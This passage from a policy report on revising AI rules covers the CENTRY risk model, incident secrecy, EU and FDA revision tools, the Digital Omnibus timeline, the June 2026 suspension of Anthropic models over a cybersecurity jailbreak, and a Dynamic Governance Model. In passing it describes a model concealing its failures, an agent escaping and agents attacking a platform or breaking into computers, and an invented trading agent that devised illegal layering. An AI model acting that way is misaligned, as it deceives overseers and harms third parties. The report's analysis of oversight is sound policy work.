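Regulators could also try to estimate risk continuously from a system's behaviour, without waiting for an incident. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model for this. They define risk as expected harm and divide it approximately among three parts of an AI system:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

CENTRY never observes these risks directly. Its main input is a continuing record of how the system interacts with its surroundings. It also needs starting beliefs about the three parts, a measure of harm and a limit, or "budget", for each part's risk. Records that link past behaviour to a known cause can improve the estimates but are optional. The model then repeats four steps:

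1. **Predict** how the system will behave next.
2. **Surprise:** measure how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction.
3. **Explain** the difference by estimating which hidden risks could have caused it.
4. **Learn** by updating the model with the new evidence.

CENTRY tracks fast changes in behaviour separately from slow changes in the underlying risks, so that one day of unusual behaviour does not look like a lasting fault.

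A much simpler example shows the kind of updating involved. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a hiring tool's training data are seriously flawed. If they are, an unusual run of rejections appears in 20 per cent of weeks, and if they are not, in 5 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, a week with such a run changes the odds to

new odds = old odds × (0.20 ÷ 0.05)

The odds of a flaw rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. A second such week raises the probability to 64 per cent. A quiet week multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the estimate falls slowly. This example takes the rates as given, but CENTRY has to estimate them, and it estimates many hidden quantities together.

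The output is a risk rating for each part, which CENTRY compares with the budgets. It then adjusts the use of data, computing resources or models to reduce risk. The separate ratings matter because the overall test uses their total, which can be within the limit even when one part is over its budget. With budgets of 2, 1 and 3, for example, ratings of 4, 0.5 and 1 would pass because they total 5.5 out of 6, although the data risk is twice its limit.

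The evidence for CENTRY is theoretical so far. Banerjee and Raju prove results about matters such as false alarms, detection delays and staying within budget, each under stated assumptions, and give an illustrative example. Applying the model to a real product would require quantifying harm, which is hardest for rare catastrophes and violations of rights. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the three parts are a first approximation. The basic version has no separate terms for human oversight, outside tools or interactions among AI systems, all of which mattered in the Hugging Face break-in, though users could add them.

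Under-reporting would also affect CENTRY. If a model concealed its failures, or users gave up complaining, the regulator would see fewer reported failures and the estimated risk would fall, even if the actual risk had not. A regulator could reasonably use a tool like this to decide which systems to inspect first, but not to exempt a system from inspection.

### Secrecy and candour

California exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies after weighing the risks. The yearly summary for legislators must be anonymous and aggregated. Developers can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely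 can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

There are good reasons for some of this. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies are more likely to be frank if their reports aren't immediately publicized or used against them in lawsuits. But another developer whose system has the same flaw may never hear about it. Reports are also hard to anonymize because there are so few companies. For example, a summary that mentioned an attack by hundreds of agents on a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news.

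In American aviation, pilots and other staff can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. NASA removes identifying details and shares the reports so that others can learn from them. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. For similar reasons, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect AI developers that report early and candidly.

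An AI version of aviation incident reporting would need stricter conditions, because the reports would come from a few powerful companies rather than thousands of pilots. A company's protection could depend on keeping the logs, giving investigators access and fixing the fault by a deadline. After the fix, the regulator could publish a technical account of the failure for other developers, leaving out the details an attacker would need.

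## How the rules are revised as AI changes

For more candid incident reports to change a rule, somebody needs the power to act on them, and preferably a deadline for doing so. In what scholars now often call planned adaptive regulation, a regulator commits at the outset to gather new evidence and to revise the rule in response. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that did both, and found few.

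Air quality is the usual example. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, while public money pays for research on the open questions. The agency set the yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. It has often missed the deadline, but because the deadline is in the law, campaigners could sue and get a court to order it to finish the review.

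### Seven ways to change a rule

Legislators have several ways to plan for revision, which differ in how fast they work, who can correct a mistake, and how well companies can predict the result.

| Tool | Speed | Accountability | Predictability for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Drafting time, then three to six months of scrutiny | Parliament or the Council can block it | Good, because the law lists what can change |
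| Guidance | Potentially weeks, but often late | Weak: nobody votes on it, though courts can disagree | Moderate |
| Code of practice | Ten months for the EU's first | Weak: companies can refuse to sign | Moderate |
| Scheduled review | Fixed date, but no change need follow | Depends on who must respond to the findings | Good for the date, poor for the outcome |
| Expiry clause | Fixed date | Strong: legislators must vote to keep the rule | Poor as the date approaches |
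| Sandbox | Months for each participant | The supervising authority agrees the plan | Good for participants only |
| Change approved in advance | Days, once the regulator has approved the plan | Strong if the regulator checks the plan properly | Very good within the plan |

The AI Act relies heavily on delegated acts, including for changes to the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission's main powers to adopt them run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, or block an individual act within three months of receiving it, a deadline either can extend to six months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block an act, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against blocking it.

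An expiry clause ends a rule unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review the rule, but they may run out of time. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, although nobody had shown that it had stopped working. Congress revived it only in November.

Reviews are gentler. SB 53's yearly review, for instance, can end in a recommendation that legislators ignore.

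A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product under supervision for a limited time. Regulators can use it to find where a rule fails before many people depend on the product. In the EU version, the firm and the authority agree on a plan that includes safeguards and may include tests on real users. A firm that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but still has to pay for any damage it causes. However, the evidence from sandboxes is biased because firms choose whether to apply, and a firm with something to hide is unlikely to do so.

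### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of medical AI often want to retrain their software, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress gave the agency a legal basis for approving some changes before they happen, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI two years later. For software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the process would be:

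1. **Describe the changes.** The company lists the specific modifications it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from new brands of scanner. "Improving the algorithm" would be too vague.
2. **Write the protocol.** For each change, the company states what data it will collect, how it will retrain and test the software, what result counts as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform hospitals.
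3. **Assess the impact.** It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. **Get approval.** The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device.
5. **Make the change.** The company follows the protocol and keeps records. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.
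6. **Apply again for anything else.** Using the software to look for tumours, for example, would fall outside the plan.

Which new versions pass depends largely on how the protocol sets the pass mark. Suppose it requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs detected to be above 90 per cent. A version that detects 190 of 200 passes, because its interval runs from about 91 to 97 per cent. A version that detects 184, or 92 per cent, fails because its interval starts at about 87 per cent. If the company could keep testing new versions on the same 200 images, one might eventually pass by luck, so the protocol should also require fresh images or limit the number of attempts.

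Under a similar rule in the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after sale do not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified at the original one. But the provider of a system that ranks CVs carries out that assessment itself, so it would also approve its own planned changes.

The method suits devices with one purpose and a measurable error rate. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the abilities that its next large training run will produce, but it could still agree with a regulator in advance on which tests it must repeat after a routine update.

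### Timing one full revision

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) can be used to measure how long a whole revision of the rules takes. Secondary sources give different adoption dates because Parliament voted, the Council approved the text and the two institutions signed it on different days. The Official Journal version is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It was published on 24 July, and the law entered into force three days later.

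| Step | What happened | Date | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The Commission opened the first of several consultations that asked about problems with digital rules | 9 April 2025 | 0 |
| Decide | It asked for evidence on a package of simplifications | 16 September 2025 | 160 |
| Draft | It published its proposal | 19 November 2025 | 224 |
| Adopt | Parliament and the Council signed the law | 8 July 2026 | 455 |
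| Apply | The law entered into force | 27 July 2026 | 474 |
| | The new bans began to apply | 2 December 2026 | 602 |

The early dates come from the European Commission's proposal for the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Adoption took half of the 474 days. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March, the Council promised on 13 May to accept the negotiated text, and Parliament voted for it on 16 June.

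This was quick for EU legislation, and it had to be, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun six days after the law entered into force.

It was slow compared with the pace of AI releases. During the same 474 days, OpenAI released at least four numbered models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by less than three months, so one or two new models could be released during the period Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act.

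Suppose each revision takes 15.6 months, the figure for the Omnibus, starts with fresh evidence, and begins as soon as the last one has taken effect. The evidence behind a rule would then be about 16 months old when the rule starts to apply, and almost twice that, about 31 months, just before the next rule replaces it. No plausible reform would make legislation as fast as model releases, but legislators can keep details that date quickly, such as test questions, out of the law and use the slow legislative procedure for duties, rights and penalties.

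One part of the Omnibus moved faster. The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added one after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the turn of the year. The ban applied about 11 months after the scandal. That speed depended on luck, because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament.

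### The Digital Omnibus: adaptation or retreat?

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV rankers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in each member state, or shared with others | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of artificial content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

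Raposo counts a 17-month delay for stand-alone systems, but the legal dates give 16.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and many national authorities were late. The Commission had proposed a more adaptive approach, in which the duties would start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table for high-risk systems. Legislators kept only those final dates. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, and slow drafting of the standards does not by itself delay the duties further. But the duties cannot start sooner if the standards arrive early, and they will start on schedule even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them again.

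The delay will permanently affect some products. The high-risk duties do not cover most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a CV ranker in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting those duties. It would also have a reason not to fix a bias in the tool if the fix required a significant redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption was in the original Act, but the delay gave providers 16 more months to qualify for it.

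Some of the changes made the law stricter or easier to enforce. Besides adding new bans, the Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other posts. The Omnibus also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. Without such data, an employer may be unable to check whether its AI tool marks down people with disabilities.

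Whether this counts as adaptation depends partly on the evidence behind it. The Commission received 718 responses to its first consultations, 513 to its later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small firms. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million but carried out no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept, since it could have considered a shorter delay or a delay only for duties that lacked a standard. There was also no evidence of whether the high-risk duties reduced harm, because they had never applied.

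The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Raposo thinks it merely gave Brussels more time. That seems right for the high-risk duties, although delaying them was reasonable when the standards did not exist. The delay fixed a failed timetable rather than being planned adaptation, and the exemption for older systems makes the law a partial retreat. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to defend.

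### Eighteen days in June

A government can act quickly without a planned procedure, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, inside or outside the country. The department did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check their nationality, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

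The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

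The concern was a jailbreak that could get around Fable 5's limits on some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) relays reports that Amazon's security researchers found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. The order followed within about a day. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the letter gave no specific details. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings.

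Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the order on voluntary testing, which expressly could not be used to require licences. The Commerce Department instead relied on export control law, and it is unsettled whether that law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, so some people suspected retaliation. Rasser argues that the process was bad even if the government's technical case was sound.

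He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, safeguards against industry and political influence, and remedies in proportion to the problem. For a jailbreak, a graduated set of responses might look like this:

| Evidence | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report | The developer lets officials and an outside tester try to reproduce the jailbreak | Two days |
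| Testers reproduce it | The developer must fix it and watch for attempts to use it | Until a tester confirms the fix |
| The fix fails, and serious harm is likely | The developer blocks the risky tasks or limits them to verified customers | Two weeks, renewable |
| Serious harm is imminent, and narrower steps would not prevent it | The developer takes the model offline | A few days, unless an independent reviewer extends it |

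Some arithmetic shows why the length of a shutdown matters as well as its severity. Suppose people using a jailbreak would do $10 million of harm a day, and a shutdown costs users $6 million a day. A filter that stops nine-tenths of the harm takes two days to build. Shutting the model down for those two days gives a net benefit of

2 × (10 − 6) = $8 million

With the filter in place, a shutdown would prevent only $1 million of harm a day. Another 16 days offline would therefore produce a net loss of

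16 × (6 − 1) = $80 million

Nobody knows such figures on the first afternoon, and the possible harm from a model that can hack could be far greater. A government may therefore be right to suspend a model first and investigate afterwards. An expiry clause is most useful in these cases, because officials would have to produce evidence within days to keep the model offline.

Rasser expects critics to object that companies or politicians would capture a new agency. He replies that the existing system is more exposed to capture, because officials acted on one technology company's unverified claims about another. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce. An agency would not remove the politics, but a company could at least appeal a decision that cited evidence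 and a legal test.

### The Dynamic Governance Model

Rasser's agency would need an act of Congress. In *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) propose a way to keep revising rules without a new agency. They and two colleagues held 49 interviews with technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff, and used software to classify 150 AI bills from the 2023–24 Congress. The interviewees agreed that the current system was inadequate but disagreed on what should replace it.

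The government first chooses a policy goal, which could come from an executive order, an agency's rule or a new law. The model then has three parts, and the process can start with any of them:

- **Evaluation standards.** Government, industry and civil society agree how to measure whether AI systems meet the goal, and update the measures as the technology changes. Leadership rotates so that no company dominates.
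- **A market for audits.** Independent firms check systems before and after release and award graded certificates. Certified companies might get faster approvals or temporary protection from liability.
- **Accountability and liability.** Legislators and courts decide how developers, deployers and users share responsibility for harm, and companies keep records that let others trace a decision.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), the longer working paper, describes this as combining rules set in advance with existing legal remedies after harm occurs.

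In the main example, which is invented, a bank lets AI agents trade shares at high speed, and within weeks regulators notice odd price swings. An independent auditor finds that an agent has been placing orders to create false interest in some securities, trading at the resulting prices and then cancelling the original orders. The agent developed this illegal practice, called layering, on its own while trying to maximise profit. The financial regulator, industry and civil society then update the standards to require banks to test trading agents for layering, and a bank that fails to do so faces legal liability.

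The example illustrates a revision loop well, but the loop depends on existing powers. Financial regulators can already demand a bank's records, and layering was illegal before the AI system used it. In the model, an auditor examines the bank because the audit is mandatory. A standards partnership cannot make an audit mandatory without the backing of an agency or a law.

In other fields there may be no such power. If a developer's agents broke into another company's computers during a test, no American agency would have clear authority to order an audit of the developer's test procedures. The developer could refuse an audit, as it can refuse government testing now. Courts could make it pay for the damage, and insurers might insist on audits, but both work slowly. The liability part of the model also needs legislators or judges to settle who is responsible, so the model avoids a new bureaucracy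 but may still need Congress to act.

Carvão and colleagues accept that the audit market does not yet exist and warn of "audit and process theater". They would build the market gradually and have the standards cover auditors too. Another weakness is that their example ends with a test for layering, so an agent that invented a different form of manipulation could still pass. The partnership would do better to require tests for manipulation in general, including layering.

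This approach is most useful where an agency already has authority but lacks technical knowledge, as in finance, medicine or aviation. For frontier models, someone first has to create the power to compel compliance.

### Investment, lobbying and loosening

Companies complain, with reason, that changing rules makes it harder to invest. The Omnibus cost some of the most conscientious firms money, because they had prepared for August 2026 while others waited. Suppose that preparing on time wastes €100,000 if legislators postpone a rule, and that waiting costs an extra €200,000 in rushed work if they do not. With p as the probability of postponement, waiting is cheaper when

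p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 200,000

or when p is above two-thirds. Each postponement makes the next one seem likelier, so more firms wait. Few are then ready when the date approaches, which gives legislators a reason to postpone again.

But a fixed rule can also deter investment if it requires an outdated test or if investors expect a scandal to lead to sudden restrictions. The 18 days in June probably alarmed Anthropic's customers more than a published schedule of reviews would have. Firms can cope with changes to a rule if they know which parts may change, when, and on what evidence. The FDA's plans specify this for a single product.

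Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. As on standards committees, large companies can afford to take part every time, whereas a rejected job applicant probably does not know there is a consultation. For the Omnibus, the Commission organised a panel of small businesses and many meetings with stakeholders, but described no panel of people whom AI systems assess. The 49 interviews behind the Dynamic Governance Model were also with people from industry and government rather than the public. Freezing the rules would not end lobbying, since companies would concentrate on the original bill. Grants like those for standards work could reduce the imbalance, as could publishing the evidence for each change and who supplied it.

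Lobbyists may also be able to end a law with an expiry clause just by delaying the vote to renew it, whereas weakening a permanent law requires a majority for a new one.

Flexible rules can also be loosened as easily as tightened. Anthropic used the flexibility of its own policy to drop its commitment to pause. The Omnibus loosened some rules and tightened others. Further loosening is due by August 2027, when the Commission must have adopted delegated acts that exempt makers of some regulated products from AI Act duties where product law already protects people at least as well. Under the Omnibus, these acts may not reduce the overall level of protection, but this limit is useful only if someone checks that the acts comply.

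A rule that could only become stricter would avoid this danger but would accumulate duties that no longer helped anyone. Legislators could instead require published evidence for any lasting change to tighten or loosen a rule, and decide what happens when that evidence is missing. Without it, an emergency restriction would lapse, while an established protection would stay in force until someone showed that people were as safe without the protection.
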